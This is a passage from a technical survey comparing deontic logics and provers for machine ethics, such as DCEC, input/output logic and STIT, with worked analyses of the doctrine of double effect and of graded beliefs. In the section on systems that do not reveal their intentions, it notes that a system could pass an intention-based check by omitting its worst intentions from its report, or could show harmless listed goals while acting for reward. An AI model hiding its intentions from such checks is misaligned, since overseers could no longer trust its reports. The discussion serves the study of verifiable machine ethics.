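The ward's norms are (⊤, *d*), (*d*, ¬*a*) and (¬*d*, *a*), where ⊤ always holds. Given the fact ¬*d*, the first and third norms apply and yield *d* and *a*. The second does not apply because *d* is only an output. The robot therefore has a duty to alert the doctor and no duty to keep quiet. But the last step also combines the outputs into *d* ∧ *a*, a duty to both give the dose and alert the doctor, which is the pragmatic oddity again. That step also derives "mail the letter or burn it" from "mail the letter".

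Other versions feed outputs back in as new conditions, so here *d* would trigger the second norm and the outputs would contradict each other. A constrained version prevents this by setting aside as few norms as necessary to keep the outputs consistent with the facts. It sets aside (⊤, *d*) and leaves only the duty to alert, which is the right instruction after noon. A program can still detect the violation by comparing the results with and without the constraint.

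In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) consider proof systems for input/output logic to be at an early stage. Their own system adds norms to classical propositional logic as extra inference rules. Each line of a proof records what the premises must and must not imply. In one example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing verses from the Torah, unless it is night. The rule derives the duty from the facts that he is male and praying, and records that "it is night" must not follow from the premises. If the premise that it is night is added later, a program can detect from that line's own record that the conclusion no longer holds.

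We could encode the missed dose in the same style. The rule for giving the dose would apply only if ¬*d* does not follow, and the rule for alerting the doctor would apply only if it does. Once the robot has missed the dose, only the second rule applies.

Piazza and Sabatini prove that their calculi are complete for *credulous* reasoning, which accepts a conclusion if at least one maximal consistent way of applying the rules leads to it. They argue that a more sceptical approach would rule out viable obligations too early. But if the robot has one dose and two patients who need it, it can prove a duty to treat the first and, separately, a duty to treat the second. Neither proof shows that the other exists. If the robot acted on the first proof it found, the order in which it found the proofs would settle the dilemma, so it should also search for proofs of conflicting duties.

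### Who sees to it

Logics of agency, such as Horty's STIT logic, distinguish what happens from what an agent's choice guarantees. Van Berkel and Lyon built sixteen sound and complete proof systems for these logics, including one for Horty's.

To test a formula, the search starts from a world where the formula is false and derives what else must hold, adding further worlds as needed. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, the search has produced a proof. Otherwise, the remaining worlds describe a countermodel. Van Berkel and Lyon did not show that such searches always end. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives an algorithm that always stops with a proof or a finite countermodel if the number of agents is fixed in advance.

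These logics do not help much with the missed dose. They have no conditional obligation operator, and their unconditional one obeys K and necessitation, so the translations that fail in SDL fail here too. They also do not represent the passage of time. A programmer could describe the ward separately before and after noon, with a duty to give the dose in the first description and a duty to alert the doctor in the second, but that would mean solving the puzzle by hand.

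They are more useful when several agents share a task. Suppose a code requires a robot to ensure that a door is shut and a nurse to ensure that it is open. In SDL with a separate operator for each agent, this code is consistent. In Horty's logic, an agent must be able to guarantee whatever it ought to do, and any choice by one agent must be compatible with any choice by another. If the robot could guarantee that the door is shut and the nurse that it is open, both could do so at once, and the door would be both shut and open. The prover can therefore report that the code is inconsistent. The AI Act also divides responsibility between agents. Lawniczak points out that when a body that assesses AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the resulting duty falls on the authority that supervises it.

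Specialised proof systems have an advantage over LogiKEy here. Lawniczak embedded a temporal logic of agency in Isabelle. The provers derived most of its axioms, but Nitpick could not find a model of the logic, presumably because all its models are infinite and Nitpick searches only finite ones.

### Is DCEC's extra expressiveness worth the cost?

DCEC's developers argue that many ethical principles depend on what an agent knew, believed or intended, and that simpler languages either leave this out or handle it incorrectly, as in the murder case with Moe's knife. The AI Act supports the first claim, since a provider's duty to take corrective action depends on what it has reason to believe about its system. Benzmüller and colleagues also doubt that propositional logic is enough for most regulations, and cite the DCEC work on double effect as evidence that deontic logic needs quantifiers.

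But DCEC is not the only way to get this expressiveness. LogiKEy users have automated the Wise Men puzzle, in which each person reasons about what the others know, by combining operators for individual and common knowledge. In a simple embedding, however, a name refers to the same individual in every world, so stating that Moe *is* the owner of the knife would bring back the contradiction in the murder case. Users can avoid this by treating "the owner of the knife" as a description that can refer to different people in different worlds.

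Fuenmayor and Benzmüller criticise earlier work on machine ethics, including the DCEC formalisation of double effect, for problems such as contrary-to-duty cases, but they do not specify which criticisms apply to which system. The preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* similarly suggests that machine ethics researchers have overlooked deontic paradoxes and conflicting norms. This is not quite fair to Bringsjord and colleagues, who raised Chisholm's puzzle against their own proposal in 2006. A more accurate criticism is that DCEC cannot derive an unconditional duty to alert the doctor, which defeasible deontic logic derives in two steps.

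The less expressive systems also come with stronger guarantees, as the table shows.

| System | Can express | Decidable | What has a proof | Conflicting duties | Mental states | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCEC | quantifiers, events, time | no | soundness and completeness still open | can coexist, but two believed duties that the agent cannot both fulfil give a contradiction | yes | ShadowProver |
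| System E in LogiKEy | conditional duties; quantifiers optional | yes, without quantifiers | the embedding matches E | everything becomes obligatory | can be added | Isabelle/HOL |
| Defeasible deontic logic | ranked rules, chains of duties | yes, without variables | conclusions are consistent if the facts are | the higher-ranked rule wins; otherwise neither | no | answer-set version from 2024 |
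| Obligations as constraints | rules, clock times | yes, without variables | SDL's axioms hold | no solution without added exceptions | no | s(CASP) |
| Input/output logic | pairs of propositional formulas | yes | soundness and completeness | constrained version sets norms aside | no | early experiments in Isabelle |
| Default deontic calculi | propositional rules with exceptions | yes | soundness and completeness | a separate proof for each duty | no | published calculus |
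| Logics of agency | agents and choices | yes, for a fixed number of agents | soundness and completeness | a contradiction, or everything becomes obligatory | no | published algorithm |

LogiKEy's software is still in use. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes its use in teaching, with files available online.

The systems' speeds are hard to compare because researchers have timed them on different problems. Isabelle took milliseconds on the data-protection contradiction and under a second on Gewirth's argument, though the time for Gewirth's argument covers only checking a finished proof. Both times date from 2019. ShadowProver's times from 2024 and s(CASP)'s from 2026 are for other problems, and the s(CASP) test did not involve obligations. A fair comparison would give every system the same norms, including some that conflict and some that agents have violated,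 and would record wrong answers as well as times.

Defeasible deontic logic looks like the better choice for a ward with a fixed list of rules and reliable sensors, because it handles the missed dose correctly and its running time is predictable. DCEC becomes more attractive when a rule depends on someone's state of mind, or when the robot must work out whether the person giving it orders is lying or confused.

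## A worked case in the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a moral principle that depends on an agent's state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In a common medical example, a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctrine can permit this, but not if the doctor gives the same dose in order to kill the patient.

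The drug and the outcome may be identical in both cases, so a program needs to represent intentions to tell them apart, which DCEC can do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to formalise the doctrine because many legal systems use it and because they believed that ordinary people follow it.

### Do people follow the doctrine?

To support the claim about ordinary people, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a 2006 study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, which tested three principles of harm, and a 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues. The 2007 study gave a large number of participants 19 trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that harms someone else. Participants chose between acting and doing nothing. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, the participants' choices followed the doctrine regardless of their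 background, their ethical views or the order of the problems.

There is at least one exception. In the third of the four problems that Hauser and colleagues describe in detail, someone harms one person as a means of saving several, and participants still tended to consider this permissible. The 2007 study's title also refers to a "dissociation" between people's judgements and their justifications, so the doctrine may predict people's answers without being the reason they would give.

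It is also unclear whether a robot should follow the rule people apply to each other. In a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people judged a dilemma differently when a robot, rather than a human, had to decide. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take this to show that robots need rigorous models of the doctrine, but it could equally mean that robots need a different principle.

### The conditions and their formulas

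Suppose agent *a* performs an action of type α at time *t* in situation σ. The action complies with the doctrine if it meets the conditions below. The formulas come from the July 2017 preprint of the paper.

| | Condition | Formula, slightly simplified |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | the action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)) |
| F2 | the net good exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ Σ*y* (Σ*f* in Start μ(*f*, *y*) − Σ*f* in End μ(*f*, *y*)) > γ |
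| F3a | the agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, holds(*g*, *y*)) ∨ I(*a*, *t*, ¬holds(*b*, *y*)) |
| F3b | the agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, holds(*b*, *y*)) and Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, ¬holds(*g*, *y*)) |
| F4 | no bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(holds(*b*, *t*1), holds(*g*, *t*2)) |
| F5 | the agent would rather not have to act | none |

Start is the set of fluents that the action starts, and End is the set that it ends. The utility function μ gives the value of a fluent at a moment. A good fluent *g* has positive utility and a bad fluent *b* has negative utility, so ending a bad fluent is a good effect. The sum in F2 runs over every moment *y* after the action, up to a chosen horizon *H*. The symbol ▷ means "is a means to".

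The doctrine therefore combines a condition from ethical theories based on duties and prohibitions (F1) with one from theories that judge an action by its consequences (F2).

### Two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate two of the problems from the 2007 study, using the event calculus to work out where the trolley is and whom it hits. The trolley is at the start of track 1 at moment 0 and moves forward one position per moment. Two people, P1 and P2, are at positions 4 and 5 and cannot get out of the way.

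- **Switch:** When the trolley reaches position 3, the agent can divert it to the start of track 2. A third person, P3, is at position 3 on that track.
- **Push:** There is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1. This stops the trolley and kills P3.

If the agent does nothing, the trolley hits P1 at moment 4 and P2 at moment 5. If the agent diverts the trolley, it hits P3 at moment 6. If the agent pushes P3, the trolley hits P3 at moment 3.

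Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. In the reported results, the switch meets F1 to F4, while the push meets all but F4. The program therefore permits the switch but not the push, as the doctrine requires.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
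| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. These times are short enough for many decisions, though perhaps not for urgent ones such as whether to divert a real trolley. More seriously, the formulas in the preprint do not produce the reported verdicts.

### An extra negation

The stray negation before O in F1 makes explicitly permitted actions fail the test and lets forbidden ones pass. If Γ forbade pushing people onto tracks, the push would still meet F1, because the prohibition does not help prove that the push is permitted.

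The trolley cases do not reveal the mistake. The paper describes no rule in Γ that forbids or explicitly permits either action, and if there is no such rule, both actions meet F1 whether or not the extra negation is included. Testing a forbidden action would have revealed the mistake.

Removing the negation may not be enough. In DCEC's grammar, the agent of a required or forbidden act is *a*∗, the agent as it thinks of itself, but F1 has plain *a*. A prohibition written according to the grammar would not match the formula the prover searches for when checking F1, unless a programmer adds a rule connecting the two.

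### Counting lives saved

F2 adds the utilities of the fluents that an action starts and subtracts the utilities of those it ends. If we include indirect effects, the switch starts dead(P3). It prevents dead(P1) and dead(P2) from starting but does not end them, because P1 and P2 were never dead.

Suppose the horizon is moment 10. The agent flips the switch at moment 3, so the sum covers seven moments:

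- As printed: 7 × (−1) = −7, which is below 0.5.
- Counting prevented deaths as ended: 7 × (−1 − (−2)) = 7, which is above 0.5.

If we count only the immediate effect, a change of track, the printed sum is 0 and the switch still fails. To get the reported verdict, we have to count the deaths an action prevents, which requires comparing it with doing nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both possibilities and used the results for F2, so their program probably makes this comparison even though the formula does not.

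The program needs to compare an action with its alternatives, not only with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could also pull a brake that would stop the trolley without hurting anyone. Using the switch would still be better than doing nothing, and F1, F3 and F4 do not mention alternatives, so the program would permit the agent to kill P3 needlessly. We could prevent this by adding a condition that no other permitted action achieves the same good with less harm.

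The horizon also affects the verdict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that increasing it gives stronger versions of the doctrine. This is true of F3b and F4, which then cover more moments, but a longer horizon makes F2 easier to meet when an action has a lasting benefit. A net benefit of 0.001 per moment exceeds the threshold after 501 moments. The doctrine is supposed to require that the good outweigh the harm by a significant amount, so the threshold should rise with the horizon, or the sum should count each death only once. A horizon that is too short can leave out harm. If the simulation stops at moment 5, it ends before the diverted trolley reaches P3.

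### Intending the good effects

F3a has the same problem as F2. Deaths are the only fluents with nonzero utility, and the switch does not end any death, so the agent has no good effect to intend. Counting prevented deaths as ended solves this too.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add in prose that F2 should still hold after we remove "all other good effects". If we keep only one good effect, such as saving P1, it exactly balances the death of P3, and diverting the trolley fails F2. They presumably mean removing only the good effects the agent does not intend. An agent that wants to save P1 but doesn't care about P2 is then not permitted to divert the trolley, even though P2 would benefit just as much.

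F3b requires that there be no proof that the agent intends harm, so it can wrongly hold if Γ leaves out one of the agent's intentions. It can also wrongly hold when Γ includes the intention. Suppose P3 owns a knife, and the agent intends the owner of the knife to die. DCEC does not substitute one name for another inside an intention, so it cannot derive that the agent intends P3 to die. If the program has listed the bad effect as dead(P3), F3b holds and the intended killing looks like a side effect.

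### Is the death a means?

To decide whether one fact is a means to another, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove the people and things involved in the first fact and check whether the second still holds. They use two functions:

- ⊙(*f*) is the set of names in the fluent *f*. For example, ⊙(dead(P3)) contains only P3.
- ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulas in Γ that do *not* mention anything in θ.

They then define ▷(holds(*f*, *t*1), holds(*g*, *t*2)) as provable from Γ exactly when two conditions hold:

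1. Γ ⊢ *t*2 > *t*1
2. If Γ ⊢ holds(*f*, *t*1) and Γ ⊢ holds(*g*, *t*2), then Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) ⊢ ¬holds(*g*, *t*2)

Three similar definitions cover facts that do *not* hold, such as P1 not being dead.

The method works well for the two trolley cases when we follow its description in words. In the switch case, we remove every formula that mentions P3. The agent still diverts the trolley and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death is not a means to saving them. In the push case, we also remove the statement that the agent pushes P3, because it mentions P3. The trolley then hits P1 and P2, so P3's death is a means to saving them.

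The formula does the opposite. ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) is already the theory without P3, so subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that mention P3. From these, we cannot derive how the trolley moves or where P1 and P2 are, so we cannot prove that either of them dies. P3's death therefore does not count as a means in either case, and the push no longer fails F4. F4 is the only condition that separates the two cases, so the error removes the difference between them. Deleting "Γ −" from the formula corrects the error.

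The definition also wrongly uses "if … then", which is automatically true when the facts in the "if" part are not both provable. So if the doctor is healthy, the doctor's illness counts as a means to every later fact. This does not affect F4, which covers only effects that actually hold, but the operator would give absurd results elsewhere. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix this.

### Removing a person and removing a harm

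Even the corrected definition tests whether the agent needs P3, not whether it needs P3 to be harmed. This distinction matters because of the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the criticisms of the doctrine. Someone who pushes P3 could claim that they only needed a heavy body on the track, and that the death was a side effect because the plan would still have worked if P3 had survived.

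Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version of the doctrine that avoids this excuse. Under this version, a direct intention to affect someone in a way that will harm them counts against a choice, even if the agent does not intend the harm. Quinn argues that such a choice treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes. Applying the ▷ operator to the push gives the same result as Quinn's version, because the operator removes P3 along with P3's death.

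But the operator also treats some ordinary side effects as means. Suppose a robot asks a nurse to free a jammed dispenser, and the nurse cuts a finger doing so. If we remove every formula about the nurse, nobody frees the dispenser and the patient doesn't get the dose. The cut finger therefore counts as a means to giving the dose, and F4 forbids the robot to ask for help if it foresees the cut.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe their definition of a means as "far from perfect" and give the example of someone hitting a window with a bat. The definition correctly counts the blow as a means to breaking the window, because removing the things involved in the blow also removes the window and leaves nothing to break. They consider this unintuitive but say that the definition still works. However, it fails if the example changes slightly. If a window is dirty and someone later breaks it with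 a stone, the definition wrongly counts the dirt as a means to breaking the window, because removing the window again leaves nothing to break.

A better test would keep the people and objects and remove only the harm. The patient would still get the dose if the nurse did not cut a finger, so the cut would not count as a means. For the push, however, this test would allow the excuse that only P3's body was necessary, not the harm to P3. Any formal definition of "means" has to take a position on closeness, and choosing whether to remove the person or only the harm does so implicitly.

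Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect for cases like the third problem in the 2007 study. It permits an agent to use a harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version covers triple effect through the condition on means, but F4 forbids what triple effect permits. Dropping F4 would bring their version closer to triple effect, but it would also permit the push, which fails only F4.

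### A duty that does not fit the language

I14 derives the agent's intention from the duty to save P1 and P2. The premise stating this duty breaks DCEC's rule that the last argument of O must be a single act. It also contains a smaller error, because it includes the time as an argument of "dead", which the paper defines as taking only a person.

To make the premise fit, it seems better to let the agent have a duty to bring about a result, as the developers do in a smaller fragment of DCEC, than to replace the premise with a duty to flip the switch. With that replacement, the agent would start with a duty to perform the action whose permissibility we want to check. In the push case, it would start with a duty to push P3.

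After the push fails F4, the agent still has a duty to save two people and no permitted way to do it. The failure does not create a prohibition on pushing, because DCEC's formal language cannot express the complete test. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that an agent might therefore not know whether its own action complies with the doctrine, and that they cannot express "*a* knows that *b* knows that *c*'s action complies". They expect such statements to be hard to add, because the test refers to what the system can prove.

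### Would the agent rather not have to act?

The 2017 paper states F5 only informally, without a formula. If the action has bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to perform it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord equate this with the action being unavoidable, but an agent that overlooks a working brake can also wish it did not have to divert the trolley.

*Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* replaces the condition with a requirement that the agent desire that the situation be different and believe that it would not perform the action in a different situation. Both concern only the agent's state of mind, so an agent that overlooked the brake can still satisfy them.

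The belief contains a counterfactual conditional, "if φ were true, ψ would be true". The ordinary conditional φ → ψ cannot express this, because it is true whenever φ is false. The paper instead lets us prove the counterfactual from Γ if we can find a part of Γ that is consistent with φ and that, together with φ, proves ψ. (If φ contradicts itself, every counterfactual that starts with φ is provable.)

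In one of its examples, Γ contains "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". To prove that Socrates would not be human if he were not mortal, we keep the general law and drop the fact about Socrates. But the rule does not determine which to keep. If we instead keep the fact and drop the law, we can prove that Socrates would still be human if he were not mortal.

This freedom also affects the trolley case. Suppose the agent believes that it will flip the switch. If we keep that belief and drop the agent's other beliefs, we can prove that the agent believes it would also flip the switch in a different situation. The program can therefore derive both the belief that the doctrine requires and its opposite. A ranking of which beliefs to give up first would help. Philosophers who use possible worlds do something similar when they look for the world most like the actual one.

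The program took about 0.8 seconds to derive the desire and 8.4 seconds to derive the belief. It relied on a premise that an agent outside a dilemma will choose an action with only good effects, so much of the required conclusion was already in the premises. On 16 small test problems, it took 2.5 seconds on average to prove a counterfactual, compared with 0.17 seconds for an ordinary conditional. The program treats a set of formulas as consistent if it finds no contradiction within a time limit, so it can wrongly accept an inconsistent set whose contradiction is hard to find.

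### Self-sacrifice

Suppose the agent in the push case jumps in front of the trolley instead of pushing P3. The agent's death stops the trolley, so F4 forbids the jump, though many people would call it heroic. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe an extended version of the doctrine, DDE∗, that permits an agent to use a harm as a means if it knows the harm will affect only itself.

Knowledge implies truth in DCEC, so a robot that wrongly believes nobody else is in danger does not qualify for the exception. The robot also has to know that *it itself* will suffer the harm, not just that "the robot nearest the track" will.

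The 2017 definition of "means" makes this exception necessary for robots even when damage to the robot is a side effect. Suppose a robot scorches its arm while pulling a patient out of a fire. To test whether the scorched arm is a means, we remove every formula about the robot, including the one stating that it pulls the patient out. The patient then stays in the fire, so the definition counts the scorched arm as a means to the rescue.

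DDE∗ also changes F1 and F2 to require that the agent *believe* that the action is not forbidden and that the net good exceeds the threshold. This seems reasonable for judging how much to blame someone, since an honest mistake is different from deliberate wrongdoing. It is weaker as a test before a robot acts. If a liar convinces a robot that a dangerous drug is safe and that the hospital allows it, the robot can comply with DDE∗ when it gives the drug.

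### Other formal versions

John Mikhail had earlier analysed the doctrine in partly symbolic form, though Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider the analysis too informal to automate. Fiona Berreby and colleagues (2015) and Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya (2016) both implemented the doctrine as logic programs. Berreby and colleagues deliberately avoid counterfactuals. Pereira and Saptawijaya use them to decide whether a harm is a means, whereas the DCEC project uses them for F5.

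Martin Mose Bentzen's *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas* (2016) defines actions, causes, intentions and utilities in a formal semantics based partly on work by Judea Pearl and John Horty. An action is permitted if a certain formula is true in the model. Bentzen applies the semantics to Alan Winfield's dilemma about a robot that can save only one of two humans. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that Bentzen's calculus has no implementation.

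They object that the logic programs are extensional and so can produce contradictions when they represent knowledge, belief or intention. They also consider a purely propositional version too limited, because the doctrine involves quantities and comparisons. The concern about contradictions is valid in general but matters little in the trolley cases. The simpler definition of ⊗ assumes that everything has at most one name. Under that assumption, nobody can state that Moe is the owner of the knife, so the contradiction in the murder case cannot arise in an extensional logic either.

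The DCEC project has also modelled virtue ethics. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* describes an agent that learns virtues from people it admires. A principle like double effect helps decide whether to permit a particular act, while the virtue model is about acquiring good traits, so neither can easily replace the other.

### Systems that do not reveal their intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to use the doctrine to check other people's systems as well as their own. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same available actions and the same utilities. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car must then hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the car that did not intend to kill a dog complies with the doctrine.

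They argue that a system's intentions cannot be inferred from its utilities alone, because a system may value a result without intending it. They leave open how utility and the perceived chance of success combine, but they think an intention depends at least on both. Most people, for example, would like to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know how unlikely it is.

They therefore require a system to reveal what it intends at each moment and which actions it treats as prohibited, since it can be checked only if it does. They call this the "gray box" requirement, because it demands more than a system's inputs and outputs but less than complete access to its workings. A system could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on whether those reports were true. F3b treats an intention as absent if nobody can prove it, so a system could pass by leaving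 its worst intentions out of the report.

A classical planner meets the requirement more easily. It receives an explicit goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Each action lists its preconditions and the facts it adds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat the goal as the planner's intention. For planners, they define one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of one action and a later action adds the second.

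This definition counts some unrelated facts as means and misses some real means. Suppose a robot mops up a spill and then gives a patient a dose. The spill is a precondition of mopping, and a later action adds the fact that the patient has had the dose, so the spill counts as a means to the dose, although the two are unrelated. Now suppose a robot knocks a guard unconscious and then takes a key, which it can do only while the guard is unconscious. The guard's unconsciousness is a means to getting the key, but the definition misses it because the action that requires it is the same action that gets the key, not an earlier one. A planner should instead check whether a chain of preconditions and effects connects the harm to the goal, including chains with only one action.

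Many robots instead choose actions by maximising expected reward under uncertainty, using models called partially observable Markov decision processes. These models usually treat each state as a single unit and have no goal apart from reward. To apply the doctrine, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would divide each state into separate variables, so that a program can distinguish good effects from bad ones, and add explicit goal states to serve as intentions. But a robot might choose its actions almost entirely for their reward while its listed goals look harmless. Before relying on the check, engineers would need evidence that the listed goals influence what the robot does, which they could get by changing a goal and seeing whether the robot's actions change.

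## When beliefs change or reports conflict

Briggs points out that a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner could still do wrong, because another part of the robot must first turn camera images into statements such as "the doctor has prescribed a dose". That part will sometimes make mistakes, and DCEC does not account for them.

### Misreading a chart

Let Prescribed now mean "the doctor prescribed the dose at eight". Suppose this is false, but at nine the robot misreads the chart.

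1. P(robot, 9, Prescribed) (premise)
2. P(robot, 9, Prescribed) → K(robot, 9, Prescribed) (by I1, I3 and I4)
3. K(robot, 9, Prescribed) (from 1 and 2)
4. Prescribed (from 3, by I4)

The system now treats the misreading as a fact. If the robot reads the chart correctly at ten, the same steps yield ¬Prescribed, which makes the background theory inconsistent. Every possible duty then follows from that theory.

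A programmer could avoid this by recording chart readings as beliefs instead of perceptions, since beliefs can be false. But by IB, agents never lose a belief:

1. B(robot, 9, Prescribed) (premise)
2. B(robot, 10, ¬Prescribed) (premise)
3. B(robot, 10, Prescribed) (from 1, by IB)
4. B(robot, 10, O(robot, 10, φ, χ)) (from 2 and 3, by IB, since a contradiction implies everything)

The robot has learned that it was wrong but still holds the old belief as well as the new one. Because these beliefs contradict each other, it believes everything, including that it has every duty χ under every condition φ. I14 turns a believed duty into an intention only if the duty is real, but this is little protection. If the ward really requires the robot to unlock every door when there is a fire, the robot will intend to unlock the doors even when there is no fire, because it believes there is one. In the small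 fragment of DCEC that Govindarajulu and colleagues use to explain ShadowProver, the duty does not have to be real, so the robot could acquire the goal of switching off a ventilator.

### Beliefs with grades

The developers' remedy is the *inductive* deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC), in which beliefs have different strengths. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2017) presents an early version, based on the theory of knowledge of Roderick Chisholm, who also devised the puzzle behind the missed dose. Chisholm took it as basic that some beliefs are more reasonable than others, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried to define "reasonable" using probability and proof.

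In the 2024 version by Bringsjord and colleagues, Bσ(*a*, *t*, φ) means that *a* believes φ at time *t* with strength σ, a whole number from −5 to 5.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | certain |
| 4 | evident |
| 3 | overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt |
| 2 | likely |
| 1 | more likely than not |
| 0 | counterbalanced |

The negative grades mirror the positive ones, so −2 means "unlikely". Grade 5 is only for mathematics. Four rules determine how an agent acquires, keeps and combines graded beliefs:

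| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | S(*s*, *a*, *t*1, φ), *t*1 < *t*2 | B1(*a*, *t*2, φ) |
| Perception | P(*a*, *t*, φ) | B4(*a*, *t*, φ) |
| Persistence | Bσ(*a*, *t*1, φ), Γ ⊬ ¬Bσ(*a*, *t*2, φ), *t*1 < *t*2 | Bσ(*a*, *t*2, φ) |
| Weakest link | Bσ1(*a*, *t*, φ1), …, Bσm(*a*, *t*, φm), {φ1, …, φm} ⊢ φ, {φ1, …, φm} ⊬ ⊥ | Bmin(σ1, …, σm)(*a*, *t*, φ) |

A belief persists only if we cannot prove that the agent has lost it. A conclusion is as strong as the weakest belief used to derive it, but this rule applies only to strength grades from 0 to 5. The agent may not derive anything from beliefs that contradict each other.

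Bringsjord and colleagues present these rules as additions to DCEC. If I1 remains, a misread chart still produces a false fact, so the new rules help only if a programmer removes I1. Removing it also solves the problem of the robot with a flat battery, because the robot's intention to give a dose then leads only to a grade 4 belief that it gives the dose.

### The chart again

Let Due mean "the patient is due a dose", and suppose the robot believes at grade 3 that a prescribed dose is due.

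1. P(robot, 9, Prescribed) (premise)
2. B4(robot, 9, Prescribed) (from 1, by perception)
3. B3(robot, 9, Prescribed → Due) (premise)
4. B3(robot, 9, Due) (from 2 and 3, by weakest link)
5. P(robot, 10, ¬Prescribed) (premise)
6. B4(robot, 10, ¬Prescribed) (from 5, by perception)

No false statement has been derived as a fact. To stop the belief in line 2 from persisting until ten, we must be able to prove ¬B4(robot, 10, Prescribed), but none of the four rules lets us prove that an agent lacks a belief. We could add a rule that an agent who believes ¬φ does not also believe φ at the same or a lower grade. Line 6 would then cancel the old belief. Without this rule, the robot holds both beliefs, but the weakest-link rule prevents it from combining them to derive arbitrary duties.

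The belief in line 4 is harder to remove. The robot believed that a dose was due only because it had misread the chart, but the persistence rule does not take into account why a belief is held. The theory does not prove that the robot has stopped believing Due, so the belief persists until ten. We can fix this case by adding a belief of grade 3 that a dose is *not* due unless the doctor has prescribed it. A more general solution would be to let only directly acquired beliefs persist and derive the others again at each moment.

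None of the four rules leads from a graded belief to an intention, so someone also has to decide how strong a belief must be before the robot acts on it. Grade 3 might be enough for fetching a blanket but not for switching off a ventilator.

Missing information causes less trouble than false information. Bringsjord and colleagues gave their robot PERI.2 a puzzle in which it had to use picture clues to work out where to place nine coloured shapes. When artificial fog hid some of the clues, the robot found no proof and could not solve the puzzle, but it formed no false beliefs.

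### Settling a clash between arguments

ShadowAdjudicator, the automated reasoner for IDCEC, builds arguments for competing conclusions and favours the one with the higher grade. *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2022) illustrates this with the "Nixon diamond", a standard example in which two plausible arguments conflict. The paper uses an earlier grading scale, from −6 to 6.

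| Argument | General belief | Belief about Nixon | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon was a pacifist | Quakers are pacifists (4) | he was a Quaker (1) | 1 |
| Nixon was not a pacifist | Republicans are not pacifists (3) | he was a Republican (5) | 3 |

The conclusion that Nixon was not a pacifist wins by 3 to 1. Giancola and colleagues justify the grades by noting, for example, that Nixon formally registered as a Republican, while his parents being Quakers is weaker evidence that he was one. The method gives no answer when the grades are equal, as when two of a robot's sensors disagree about the same chart.

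Bringsjord and colleagues say the closest earlier system is OSCAR, by the philosopher John Pollock. It also assigns strengths to premises and lets stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. But OSCAR uses first-order logic, so it has no operators for what other agents know or believe.

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in 2018. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and discarded its record of her movements each time. The paper proposes giving a car several reasoners and an adjudicator. One reasoner behaves like the software in the accident and concludes at grade 1 that the car need not brake. Another keeps the record of the pedestrian's movements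 and concludes at grade 2 that it must. The adjudicator chooses to brake about 4.85 seconds before the collision. ShadowProver took about a third of a second to generate a simplified version of each argument.

*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) sets out the algorithm behind ShadowAdjudicator and applies it to driving problems and to the Monty Hall problem. In that puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens one of the other two, which has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Bringsjord and colleagues give the argument for switching grade 4, because it relies on what the contestant has seen. The argument for staying contains a step that many people accept but nobody has justified, so it gets at most grade 1.

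### Whether to destroy a hospital building

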